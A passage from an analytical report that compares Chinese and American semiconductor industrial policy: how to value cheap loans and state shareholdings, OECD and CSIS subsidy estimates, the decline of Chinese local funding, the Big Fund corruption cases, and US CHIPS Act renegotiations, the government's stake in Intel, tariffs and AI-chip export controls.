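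The American total could still grow a great deal. Leddy reports that the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee want to extend the credit beyond 2026. Varadarajan and colleagues projected about $2.3 trillion of private investment in fabs worldwide from 2024 to 2032, with 28% of it, or about $640 billion, in the United States. A 35% credit on all of that would cost about $225 billion. This is an upper limit, since much of the spending would not qualify, but an open-ended credit can cost more than a fixed fund if companies build enough.

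### How much is a cheap loan worth?

So far these corrections have raised only the American total. The $142 billion leaves out the grants, cheap loans, tax breaks and discounted land and power that Chinese chipmakers also get. Grants and tax breaks are fairly easy to add up where governments or companies publish them. Loans and share purchases are harder to count because governments may get most of the money back.

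Suppose a state bank lends a chipmaker 1 billion yuan for five years at 3%, when a private lender would have charged 6%. The company repays the billion at the end but saves 30 million yuan a year in interest, so the subsidy is 150 million yuan. Counting the whole loan as support would overstate the subsidy almost sevenfold, and ignoring the loan because the company repaid it would miss the subsidy.

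The answer depends on the private lender's rate, which nobody observes, because the private loan never took place.

| Rate a private lender would have charged | Saving per year on 1 billion yuan borrowed at 3% | Saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| 6% | 30 million yuan | 150 million yuan |
| 9% | 60 million yuan | 300 million yuan |

State banks and policy banks make most corporate loans in China, at rates close to the country's one-year lending benchmark, according to an OECD report that Euronews (2026) quotes. If almost every company borrows at about the same rate, comparing their rates will show almost no subsidy, even when the rate is too low for all the risky companies. An analyst therefore has to estimate what a private lender would charge a company with the same debts and profits. A new fab with no profits might not find a private lender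 at any rate, in which case the subsidy has no clear upper limit.

American loans raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The $39 billion already includes the $6 billion that could cover the expected cost of $75 billion in possible loans and guarantees, or about eight cents per dollar. Adding the full $75 billion to the American total would be as misleading as counting Chinese loans at face value.

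### How much is a state shareholding worth?

Shares are harder to value than loans because they have no interest rate and no repayment date. A share purchase contains a subsidy if the state pays more than a private investor would have.

A state fund can subsidize a company by buying its shares, even if the fund expects to make a profit. Suppose a fund pays 1 billion yuan for shares in a new fab and expects to sell them after ten years for about 1.5 billion, a return of 4% a year. A private investor might want 12% a year on such a risky project and would then pay only about 480 million yuan for the same shares, so the other 520 million is a subsidy. If the fund expected to earn 10% a year, the subsidy would be about 165 million yuan, and at 12% it would be zero.

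Applying those proportions to the whole $142 billion gives a subsidy of about $74 billion at an expected return of 4%, and $23 billion at 10%. Both are less than the $91 billion that the American grants and credits would cost on the Treasury's estimate, since the government doesn't normally get grants or tax credits back. (Washington's stake in Intel, covered in a later section, is an exception.) The rates in this example are guesses, but at any plausible rate China's chip funds would cost considerably less than their size. American taxpayers may therefore pay more through grants and credits than Chinese taxpayers lose through the chip funds.

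To measure the subsidy, an analyst needs to know what return a sensible investor would have expected on the day of the purchase. The return the fund eventually earns isn't a reliable substitute, because expected state support can raise share prices, as it did for companies in the Big Fund's first phase, and a chip boom can make a badly judged investment profitable.

Some Chinese support reaches companies through other companies. The OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024) describes state-owned firms that supply others with finance and materials at below-market prices. If a state-owned power company sells a fab cheap electricity, the subsidy doesn't pass through a government budget and appears only as lower profit at the power company. The OECD also finds that state-owned manufacturers tend to perform poorly, perhaps partly because they give other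 firms discounts. If so, part of the cost of industrial policy is hidden in their accounts.

Another approach is to compare the cost of making chips in the two countries. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that building and running a fab costs 37% less in China than in the United States, and they attribute the gap to government support. Comparing costs avoids the need to find and value each subsidy. But wages and construction costs are lower in China, and fabs there take less time to build, so some of the gap would exist without any subsidy. The estimate also predates the CHIPS Act. A grant and a 35% tax credit would now close much of the difference for an American fab.

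### What companies receive

The OECD has the most consistent method for comparing support across countries because it measures what large manufacturers receive. It built a database of this support because governments do not fully disclose their subsidies, especially at the local level. The OECD's *How governments back the largest manufacturing firms* (2025), an early study from the database, covered 14 industries. It found that subsidies were widespread but modest on average relative to sales, though they were large in heavy industry and semiconductors.

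The OECD's latest study, *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026), covers 15 industries from 2005 to 2024 and counts grants, tax concessions and below-market finance. Subsidies totalled USD 108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of the companies' sales. That was the highest share since 2009, when the financial crisis had raised it by cutting sales. Over the whole period, Chinese firms received on average three to eight times as much support as firms based in OECD countries, depending on the region, which the OECD calls a conservative estimate. State-owned companies received more than private ones, mostly in grants and cheap loans.

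For chips the gap is wide as well. Subsidies averaged 2% of sales for semiconductor firms worldwide, but nearly 10% for Chinese ones in 2021 and 2022, according to the OECD passage that Euronews quotes. (The next section follows the trend since then.)

Chinese chip companies can receive more subsidies relative to their sales than American ones without receiving more dollars, because they are much smaller. Kennedy puts American companies at 50.4% of world chip sales and Chinese companies at 4.5%, a ratio of about 11 to 1. If Chinese firms received subsidies worth 10% of their sales, American firms would receive the same number of dollars at a rate of about 0.9%. The true threshold is somewhat higher because these shares leave out foundries such as SMIC, but a large American chipmaker collecting a 35% tax credit on a new fab could still easily exceed it.

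Support in dollars measures how much a government is giving up, while support as a share of sales measures how far that support changes a company's prospects. A $100 million subsidy could decide whether a firm with $1 billion in sales survives, but it would make little difference to Nvidia. Chinese chip companies therefore depend on the state far more than American ones do, even in a year when American companies receive more money.

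The OECD groups companies by where they are based, so its data understate spending by governments that subsidise foreign manufacturers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix were awarded 38% of the American chip grants, but the OECD counts those payments as support for Taiwanese and South Korean firms. Its database also covers only the largest companies, so it misses most of the start-ups that Chinese local funds invest in.

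According to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*, Beijing objected that the OECD explains the rise of Chinese firms solely by subsidies and overlooks their scale, efficiency and technology. The objection overstates the OECD's claim. The OECD estimates that subsidies account for almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains in world market share, which leaves around 40% to other causes. For all the firms that grew, subsidies account for about 22% of the gains.

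A more detailed challenge comes from Zhu He and Guo Kai of the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, who studied the annual reports of more than 5,300 listed companies from 2018 to 2025. Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* summarises their case against the idea that subsidies explain China's strength in new industries. Their sample is much broader than the OECD's, which is useful because the largest firms may not be typical. But annual reports show some kinds of support more clearly than others. A company lists the grants it receives, while a cheap loan shows up only as a small interest bill. Researchers using the same accounts can therefore reach quite different totals, depending on the interest rate they think the company should have paid. Studies of listed companies also miss chipmakers that have not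 yet gone public, and state funds usually invest before that point.

### The whole of industrial policy

Estimates for the whole economy don't require deciding which company belongs to which country. In 2022 a CSIS team estimated that China spent at least 1.73% of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019, or about $248 billion, while the United States spent 0.39%, or about $84 billion. China's spending was therefore more than four times as high as a share of GDP and about three times as high in dollars. The team counted subsidies, tax incentives, cheap credit and state investment funds for all industries, and made cautious assumptions where the data were poor.

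In 2025, economists at the International Monetary Fund produced a much higher estimate for China, about 4% of GDP a year, by counting cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. Much of the difference between the two estimates for China comes from scope and method. The IMF economists did not make the same calculation for the United States, so comparing their 4% with the CSIS figure of 0.39% for the United States does not show that China spends ten times as much.

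The American figure for 2019 also predates the CHIPS Act and the large clean-energy credits of 2022. Spread over ten years, $91 billion of chip support would by itself add about 0.03% of today's GDP each year, which is too little to change the ranking. The two countries could be close to level on chips while China remains far ahead on industrial policy as a whole, because Chinese governments support so many other industries.

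Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade and subsidy measures, counts policies instead of estimating their value. Martín Espejo uses its data to calculate the share of each government's subsidy measures that cover at least one advanced or dual-use product. The American share, once far below China's, had jumped to 57% by 2017 to 2019. By 2025 to 2026, the share was 98% for China, 76% for the United States and 70% for the European Union, up from an initial 50% for the EU.

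Counting policy measures avoids guesswork about interest rates and share prices. But it gives TSMC's $6.6 billion award the same weight as a city's small grant programme, and it includes a broad measure even if only one of the products covered is advanced. These percentages are therefore good evidence of what each government wants to support and when its priorities changed, but they don't show how much it spends, since a country could direct all its subsidies at chips and still spend very little.

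## How steady is China's support?

China's goals for its chip industry have been much steadier than its funding. Chips have stayed near the top of Beijing's priorities since 2014, and the central government has refilled the Big Fund twice. But companies' cash subsidies and tax breaks have shrunk since 2022, many cities are short of money, and Beijing has been moving costs to banks, state-owned companies and investment funds. How steady the support looks to a chip company therefore depends on which part of the state provides it.

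### What has stayed the same

The State Council issued its chip guidelines in 2014 and Made in China 2025 a year later, and every Five-Year Plan since then has included chips. Few industries stay a priority for so long. Boullenois and colleagues find that high-speed rail and shipbuilding lost their prominence once Chinese firms could compete worldwide, and that planners who used to promote batteries now promote "new types of batteries". Chips are on the short list for "extraordinary measures" in the 2026 plan because China still depends on foreign chip technology, so the long commitment is partly a sign that earlier efforts fell short.

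Companies rarely lose support once they have it, even after attention shifts to other industries. CRRC, the state-owned train maker, is still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among listed companies. Steady support is reassuring for a chipmaker planning a fab that will take years to pay off, but it also means that weak firms keep money that newer ones could use.

The Big Fund's third phase is as large as its first two combined. The fund also remained a shareholder when SMIC bought out the Beijing plant in June 2026, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026).

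Beijing has protected science spending as well. Total government spending grew by about 1% a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on science and technology grew by about 5%, and the 2026 budget raises the latter by a further 7.1%. The general tax deduction for research has only become more generous. Companies could deduct 150% of their research costs in 2008 and 175% from 2018. The rate rose to 200% for manufacturers in 2021 and for other companies in 2023.

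### What has fallen since 2022

DiPippo and colleagues added up the government grants that 5,377 listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. The total rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. As a share of the companies' revenue, grants peaked at 0.46% in 2020 and fell to 0.29% by 2025. Industrial and information-technology firms, whose grants had grown fastest after 2018, lost the most in 2024.

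Tax breaks and government purchasing have also declined, while the science budget, the central bank's lending for technology and the Big Fund have grown. The figures for the science budget and the central bank's lending come from Boullenois and colleagues.

| Form of support | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Cash subsidies to listed companies | 240 billion yuan (2022) | 182 billion yuan (2025) |
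| Corporate tax breaks for listed companies | 367 billion yuan (2022) | 308 billion yuan (2025) |
| Government procurement | 4.1% of GDP (2016) | 2.5% of GDP (2024) |
| Central bank quota for technology relending | 200 billion yuan (2022) | 1.2 trillion yuan (January 2026) |
| National science and technology budget | About 1.2 trillion yuan (2025) | Nearly 1.3 trillion yuan (2026) |
| Newest phase of the Big Fund | 204 billion yuan (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |

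The fall in grants is well established. Zhu and Guo, who criticized the OECD's work, found almost the same trend as the OECD in a study that Pekingnology published, with grants falling from 227 billion yuan in 2022 to 176 billion in 2025. Both teams relied on the reports of listed companies, which produced only about 9% of China's economic output in 2023. The fall is also measured from a peak in 2022, and grants in 2025 were still more than twice their 2013 level.

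The fall in tax breaks is weaker evidence of a change in policy. DiPippo and colleagues measure a tax break as the gap between the standard 25% tax on profits and what a company actually paid. A company that makes a profit of 1 billion yuan and pays 15% has a tax break of 100 million. If its profit halves, so does the tax break, even though the law hasn't changed. Chinese companies' profits have been weak, which accounts for at least part of the decline. This kind of tax relief is worth least to companies in trouble.

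Government procurement peaked in 2016 partly because officials that year began counting slum renovation and railway construction services, which have nothing to do with technology. Since then, government offices have bought less relative to the size of the economy but have favoured Chinese computers and software more strongly.

Total support looks quite different from grants. The OECD (2026) found that subsidies, including cheap loans, reached a post-crisis high, and Reuters' *Global subsidies rebound, especially in China, OECD says* (2026) reports that China drove most of the rise. The difference is partly because the OECD's data end in 2024, but mainly because the loans are so large. Zhu and Guo report that the OECD put support for Chinese firms at 2.4% of their revenue between 2005 and 2024, including 1.6 points from cheap loans. If grants and tax breaks both fell by a quarter and loans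 stayed the same, the total would fall by only about 8%.

For chip companies, the best recent evidence comes from SMIC, China's leading foundry. In 2018 it received 1.1 billion yuan in grants, nearly 5% of its revenue and more than three times its profit. By 2025 grants were 2.3% of revenue and 22% of profit. Much of that decline is due to SMIC's growth, and the figures exclude its cheap loans and tax holidays. Still, SMIC could now survive without grants, which was doubtful in 2018.

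### Why the money ran short

Beijing set off the squeeze on local budgets. In 2020 it limited how much property developers could borrow, under a policy known as the "three red lines". Developers then bought much less land, which cut a major source of income for Chinese cities. Guidance funds had relied heavily on this income and on borrowing by city-owned finance companies, which regulators were also restricting. Cities couldn't deliver the capital they had promised to the funds. By 2023, fewer than a third of guidance funds had raised as much as they planned.

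Public finances are tight nationally too. General government revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, compared with an OECD average of around 34%, and the deficit across all government budgets reached 9% of GDP. For the central government, the limit is partly a choice. It and the state's policy banks can still borrow, but the leadership intends to keep the deficit roughly steady. Cities have less freedom because Beijing caps their bond sales.

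Local money can stop quickly, as it did in a scheme that pays households to replace old cars and appliances. The central government covers about nine-tenths of the cost, and cities must cover any spending beyond their share of the central funds. In June 2025, several local governments suspended payments when the money ran out. The central government had doubled its funding to 300 billion yuan that year, but it cut the amount to 250 billion for 2026, even though the scheme now includes more digital products, such as smartphones.

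### Short-lived funds and a closed exit

In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small, invest for the long term", Chen reports. Many local funds can't do this because of how cities set them up. They typically last six or seven years, more than half have used buy-back clauses, and local rules require them to invest in their own area. These terms are a nuisance in good years, but together they can cause a company to fail when money is scarce.

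Suppose a city opened a seven-year fund in 2018, and the fund bought into a chip start-up in 2020. The fund has to get its money out by 2025, when the company is only five years into development that may take 12 to 15. Funds usually do this by selling their shares after the company lists on a stock exchange. But regulators tightened approvals in 2023 and 2024 to support share prices, and the number of companies listing on mainland exchanges fell from 313 in 2023 to about 100 in 2024. If the contract has a buy-back clause, the founder must find the money to repay the fund. The city might once have moved the stake into a new fund, but it now has less to invest, and a fund in another province will probably want the company to move there.

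Fund managers responded to these pressures by avoiding risk. They faced strict audits, and their superiors had little tolerance for losses, so many preferred large, politically connected companies or start-ups close to listing. Boullenois and colleagues think this drove away private investors and raised the price of shares in favoured industries. The January 2025 rules that excuse honest losses are meant to change this behaviour, but they can't extend the term of a fund that is about to close.

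### Corruption and failed projects

In July 2022 Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, dropped out of contact while the authorities investigated him, according to Caixin's *Head of China's Biggest Chip Investment Fund Under Probe* (2022). They also investigated an executive of one of the Big Fund's sub-funds and Lu Jun, formerly of Sino IC Capital, which managed the Big Fund's money. The Communist Party later expelled Lu for bribery, the South China Morning Post reported. DiPippo and colleagues write that senior managers were accused of steering billions of yuan to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

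The scandal raised doubts about the fund's purpose as well as its staff. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Chip Industry Could Be Shaken Up by State Fund Chief's Probe* said even experts struggled to tell which projects deserved money. It took almost nine months to install a new president, an official from the industry ministry, according to Caixin's *China's Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Gets New Chief* (2023). Yet the prosecutions didn't interrupt the programme for long. In 2024, less than two years after the investigations became public, the state raised the fund's largest phase so far.

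The same crackdown caught Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, once one of China's most ambitious chip groups. Unigroup had borrowed heavily to buy other companies, defaulted on its bonds in late 2020, and passed to new owners in a court-supervised restructuring. Caixin's *China sentences former chip magnate to death with reprieve for corruption* (2025) reports that a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve in May 2025. Chinese courts usually commute such sentences to life in prison. Part of the case concerned real estate that Zhao arranged for an associate's company to buy cheaply between 2018 and 2021, according to Cui's *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (2025).

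Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor failed more completely. It planned an advanced fab in Wuhan but collapsed before making any chips for sale. DiPippo and colleagues blame political pressure and weak oversight for letting unqualified firms obtain and squander large state investments. Local officials wanted a leading-edge fab, and nobody with the authority to stop the project knew enough, or had enough reason, to do so.

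Any government that backs dozens of risky projects will lose money on some, so the losses at Unigroup and Hongxin don't prove that China's chip policy failed. The policy is better judged by how quickly officials stop funding projects that go wrong. They have been slow to do so, because city governments benefit from announcing a fab and are embarrassed if they have to close it.

### Beijing takes back control

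Beijing has responded to tight budgets and local waste by putting more of the money under central direction. Guidance-fund capital has become more concentrated in national funds and in a few wealthy provinces. Even state-owned companies controlled by the central government, the most patient investors in the system, cut back sharply on private-equity investing between 2021 and 2023. They returned in 2024 and 2025 with fewer and larger funds. One of these, worth 51 billion yuan, belongs to China Reform Holdings, whose chairman wrote the *Qiushi* commentaries on patience.

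Boullenois and colleagues emphasise bank lending. The central bank's relending quota for technology grew sixfold in less than four years to 1.2 trillion yuan, about 8% of new corporate lending. Regulators have also reopened the stock exchanges, but mainly to companies in industries the state favours.

The state now supplies a larger share of a smaller pool of start-up money. Government-led funds and state-owned companies provided 81% of the capital in Chinese private-equity and venture funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019. Zerone puts the 2025 share at more than 90%. Total investment remains well below its 2021 peak, so the state has made up only part of what private investors withdrew.

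Centralisation also includes limiting the subsidies that cities offer. Chinese officials use the word "involution" (内卷) for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gains, such as price wars between carmakers subsidised by cities. In June 2025 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, blamed involution on subsidy races, copycat production and the protection of local firms. Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, described a national "negative list" of subsidies that local governments may not offer. The ministry wants to prevent new illegal subsidies and deal with existing ones by category.

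The market regulator enforces the campaign. Local policies must now pass a competition review while officials are drafting them. In July 2026 the regulator announced spot checks for illegal local subsidies and said it would publicly name places that failed to correct them, according to the *Beijing News* (新京报, 2026). Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) reports that the regulator also plans to inspect the costs and prices of companies suspected of selling too cheaply.

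Beijing has tried to restrain local subsidies before. In 2014 the State Council ordered a nationwide clean-up of unauthorised local tax rebates and subsidies, and in 2016 it introduced the first competition reviews. Local officials found ways around both because their promotions depended mostly on economic growth, as they still do. After a 2024 audit found fraudulent subsidy claims, local governments recovered or reallocated about 6 billion yuan, compared with the 182 billion yuan in grants that listed companies alone reported for 2025.

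The campaign could make support for chips more reliable. If fewer cities pay for competing fabs, the remaining projects should get more money and more customers. Boullenois and colleagues see signs that officials are already choosing chip projects more selectively, although they find support spreading more thinly in most industries. But the clean-up interrupts support for companies that had counted on a city's grant. DiPippo and colleagues warn that competition between cities, though wasteful, helped Chinese industry develop quickly, and that tighter central control could weaken it.

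### Does moving costs off the budget make support last?

Support from outside government budgets is easier to sustain. The central bank can raise its relending quota without drawing on cities' land revenue, and the state can instruct its companies to buy Chinese equipment. No ministry had to provide the 5 billion yuan for China Life's chip fund.

State-owned companies bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times as much as government offices did. If rules favouring Chinese suppliers raised the cost of those purchases by half a percent, state-owned companies would pay an extra 190 billion yuan a year, more than all the cash subsidies that listed companies reported in 2025. The extra cost would show up only as slightly lower profits at thousands of companies.

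Some of these costs later return to the state. In 2025 the state injected 520 billion yuan into the major banks, mostly from the Finance Ministry, as bank profits weakened. That is nearly three times the year's reported grants to listed companies. Losses on property loans and weak demand for credit have also hurt the banks, so only part of the injection is a delayed cost of industrial policy, and nobody outside the banks can say how much.

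Economists also disagree about why so many loans are cheap. In December 2025, 58% of new bank loans had interest rates at or below the benchmark, more than double the share in 2020 and 2021. Boullenois and colleagues suspect that banks were lending more to state-owned companies and state-favoured projects. Zhu and Guo argue that the benchmark is now close to the average rate, so borrowing below it does not indicate a subsidy. They point out that mortgage rates have also been below the benchmark since 2023, because few people want to buy homes. Both explanations can be partly right, and either way, banks earn less on each loan.

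Moving costs off the budget has made support more durable for the next several years, because China's banks and state-owned companies are enormous and no single vote can cut off their money. Boullenois and colleagues expect Beijing to sustain funding far beyond what most countries can afford for at least five more years. But moving costs off the budget also hides them, which removes a useful check on spending. A finance minister who sees a grant in the budget every year may eventually ask whether it works, while a bank that rolls over a cheap loan has little reason to.

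Companies' own money has also become less dependable. The Chinese government pays directly for only about 17% of the country's research, and industrial profit margins are at their lowest in at least a decade. Growth in research spending has slowed in fields including computer hardware and software. State-directed loans are a poor replacement because banks prefer borrowers with factories and a long record. SMIC can plan years ahead with this kind of support, but a young chip designer that relies on a city fund may not know whether it will have an investor next year.

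## How steady is American support?

American support for chipmaking has changed most where the president or a cabinet secretary can change it alone. Since March 2025 the Trump administration has reopened signed awards, taken a stake in Intel, cancelled a research centre and reversed itself on selling AI chips to China. Congress has been slower and more consistent. It took more than a year to pass the CHIPS Act and has since made the law more generous twice. But Congress put end dates on its support, and the most valuable part, the chip investment credit, closes to new projects on 31 December 2026.

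### From a Senate vote to the first award

The idea of subsidising chip factories had Republican roots. The office of Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, credits Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, members of Trump's first cabinet, with first warning Congress about the country's dependence on foreign chips. In 2020 Cornyn and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill that became the basis of the programme.

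The Senate voted to fund chip subsidies in June 2021, as part of a broad bill on competition with China. The House passed a different version the following February, and the two chambers could not agree on most of the provisions unrelated to chips. They eventually passed a smaller bill centred on the chip money, with 17 Republican senators in favour, and President Biden signed it on 9 August 2022, 14 months after the Senate's first vote. Some companies waited for the bill. GlobalFoundries had committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but local media reported that it was holding back construction plans until the bill passed.

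The Commerce Department then took another 25 months to sign the first final award, $123 million for Polar Semiconductor in September 2024. It had to write the rules, take applications and investigate each applicant. Biden had also ordered the department to pursue wider aims, such as spreading the benefits to underserved regions. One applicant complained in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected", according to the Congressional Research Service. By contrast, China's State Council issued its chip guidelines and set up the Big Fund in the same year.

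Some of the American delay was useful, because officials who check a company's finances and customers for months are less likely to fund a project like Wuhan Hongxin's failed fab. But the delay also meant that the Commerce Department signed almost all the contracts in the last weeks of one administration and left the next one to carry them out.

### Asking for better terms

On 4 March 2025 President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt. He argued that tariffs would bring in factories without subsidies. He also complained that companies did not spend their awards, but most of them had signed their contracts less than four months earlier, and the contracts release money only after a company has built something.

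Congress ignored the request, and the administration turned to renegotiating the grants. At the end of March, Trump created an office in the Commerce Department, the US Investment Accelerator, to run the programme and win better deals than Biden's officials had. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Only two of the 40 projects had grants worth 5% or less of their value.

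A company can bring its grant down to 4% of its investment by taking a smaller grant or by promising to invest more. TSMC and Micron both promised to invest more. TSMC's $6.6 billion in grants is 4% of the $165 billion it now plans to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department increased Micron's award by $275 million.

Samsung's $4.7 billion grant, awarded under the old standard, is 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment. To meet the new standard of 4%, Samsung would have to raise its investment to about $119 billion or give up about $3.3 billion of the grant. It has not publicly announced either change. The Congressional Research Service could not find any award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced by July 2026.

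The best evidence against calling American support erratic is that companies that signed contracts under Biden still had them 18 months into the Trump administration, and Commerce was paying them as they reached their milestones. This evidence is limited because the government does not have to announce private renegotiations. Ten companies with preliminary terms were also still waiting for contracts in mid-July, and if their awards never arrive, they will not be counted as cuts.

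Congress made the programme more generous. In 2024 it exempted some of the subsidised fabs from federal environmental review. In July 2025, four months after Trump called for repeal, the Republican majority raised the chip credit from 25% to 35%. The same law cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed in 2022, so chips fared much better than other parts of Biden's industrial policy.

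### The government becomes Intel's largest shareholder

Intel, which had won the largest grants, was in a weak position in the summer of 2025. In early August Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump on 11 August. By the end of the month, Intel had agreed to give the government 9.9% of the company.

The government paid for its stake in Intel with $8.9 billion it had already promised the company. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's grant for commercial fabs and $3.2 billion was its award from Secure Enclave, the Pentagon's chip programme. Intel no longer had to reach milestones to collect the $5.7 billion, but conditions still applied to the Secure Enclave money. The government can also buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said this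 option was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

Trump announced that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. That is right if Intel would otherwise have met every milestone, because taxpayers would then have paid the $8.9 billion anyway and received no shares. In that case, their gain came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. But Intel had said in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio fab for lack of customers. If it would have earned only half of the $5.7 billion, the government in effect paid about $2.9 billion for the shares, still far less than they were worth.

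The deal also changed the government's leverage over Intel. Under the original contract, Commerce could withhold money if Intel did not build. The government now owns part of the company and can make it costly for Intel to sell its factories, but it has already handed over the money meant to get the new ones built. Intel gained certainty because it received at once money it might have waited years to collect.

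Other companies with grants had to consider whether the government would seek stakes in them too. GlobalFoundries said the same month that the government had taken no stake in it. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration might void parts of its deal with the government.

### The shareholder suit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is challenging the deal in a lawsuit against Intel, Tan and 11 other directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. The case reached the federal court in Delaware in April 2026, and on 21 May both the company and the government asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to Justia's public record of the filings, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

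*Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report on documents from the case that describe how the government pressed its offer. According to Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how the administration's goodwill could help it, for instance in winning customers.

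According to the board's minutes, the proposed terms were unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Paisner alleges that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be partly true, because a board can improve an offer it doesn't feel free to refuse. The notes are Intel's own record of what Shapiro said, and the department did not respond to WIRED.

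The judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Dismissal would leave the stake in place and make similar deals easier. If the case goes ahead, the larger question will be whether an agency can demand shares for a grant it has already awarded. Chinese companies that deal with the Big Fund, by contrast, know from the start that the state is buying shares.

### Shares in smaller companies

After the Intel deal, Commerce began asking for shares before it signed funding agreements. In January 2026 it offered USA Rare Earth, which produces metals for magnets, $277 million in grants and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for equity. Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements accepted similar deals. This practice is clearer than the Intel conversion because a company that dislikes the terms can decline before it has built its plans around the money.

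The department has kept making offers. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent, which are not final contracts, with seven companies for up to $874 million. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports that the department signed four more in October, worth up to $389 million.

| Company | Up to | Purpose | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Moving data between chips with light | July 2026 |
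| Kepler | $245 million | New kinds of memory for AI | July 2026 |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Equipment to stack and connect chips | July 2026 |
| Four others | $189 million | Includes low-power computing and specialist materials | July 2026 |
| Helion | $175 million | High-voltage power chips for fusion energy | October 2026 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | $85 million | Chips for heating and monitoring fusion reactors | October 2026 |
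| Vertical Semiconductor | $73 million | Power chips for advanced computing | October 2026 |
| Sibelco | $56 million | Ultra-pure quartz for chipmaking | October 2026 |

It is less clear how far these awards will make the government a shareholder. Cytera (2026) writes in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that the July funding avoids permanent state ownership. That would still allow the government to hold shares temporarily.

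Cytera welcomes the change of direction. He thinks that Washington should pay for strength at a few bottlenecks and rely on allies for the rest, and that public money can draw in the most private capital when it goes to small companies. His case is reasonable, but the list also shows how quickly priorities can change. Two fusion companies account for $260 million, or two-thirds, of the October money. Fusion reactors need unusual chips, but few people in 2022 would have called fusion a purpose of the CHIPS Act. The change required no new law because Congress gave the department wide discretion over research awards.

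### Research money and the science budget

Natcast, the planned operator of the national chip research centre, lost its award in August 2025 without a vote in Congress. Government lawyers had reversed their advice, although the statute had not changed. Natcast's members had little way to predict the decision.

The annual science budget works differently, because the president can only propose it. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computing, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. In January 2026 Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%.

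The uncertainty still hurt researchers. The National Science Foundation had cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025, and universities had to decide how many doctoral students to admit while a 57% cut to its budget was proposed. A doctoral student needs about five years of funding, so a professor who expects to lose a grant may turn one away. Congress cannot reverse that decision by restoring the money nine months later.

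### Tariffs

Trump offered tariffs as a replacement for subsidies, but companies have had trouble finding out what the tariffs would be. In August 2025 he announced a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed 25% on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and left most imports alone. Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming and that companies committing to American manufacturing will be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

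An exemption of this kind can be worth as much as a grant, and it needs no appropriation. A company that imports $4 billion of chips a year would save $1 billion a year if it were exempt from a 25% tariff. But the exemption has value only while the tariff lasts, and a president can change a tariff quickly. A fab that starts construction in 2027 may not reach full production until the 2030s, under a different president.

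Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive until December 2024, argues that companies need both tariffs and the tax credit, because tariffs give them a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes building affordable. He made this argument in a November 2026 essay, which Park (2026) summarises for the Korean news site iNews24. Gelsinger has his own interest in new fabs. In 2025 he became executive chairman of xLight, a lithography start-up to which Commerce has awarded $150 million.

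### Selling AI chips to China

Export controls have shifted more than any subsidy. The Biden administration barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded each time with a slower chip that met the limits, most recently the H20.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

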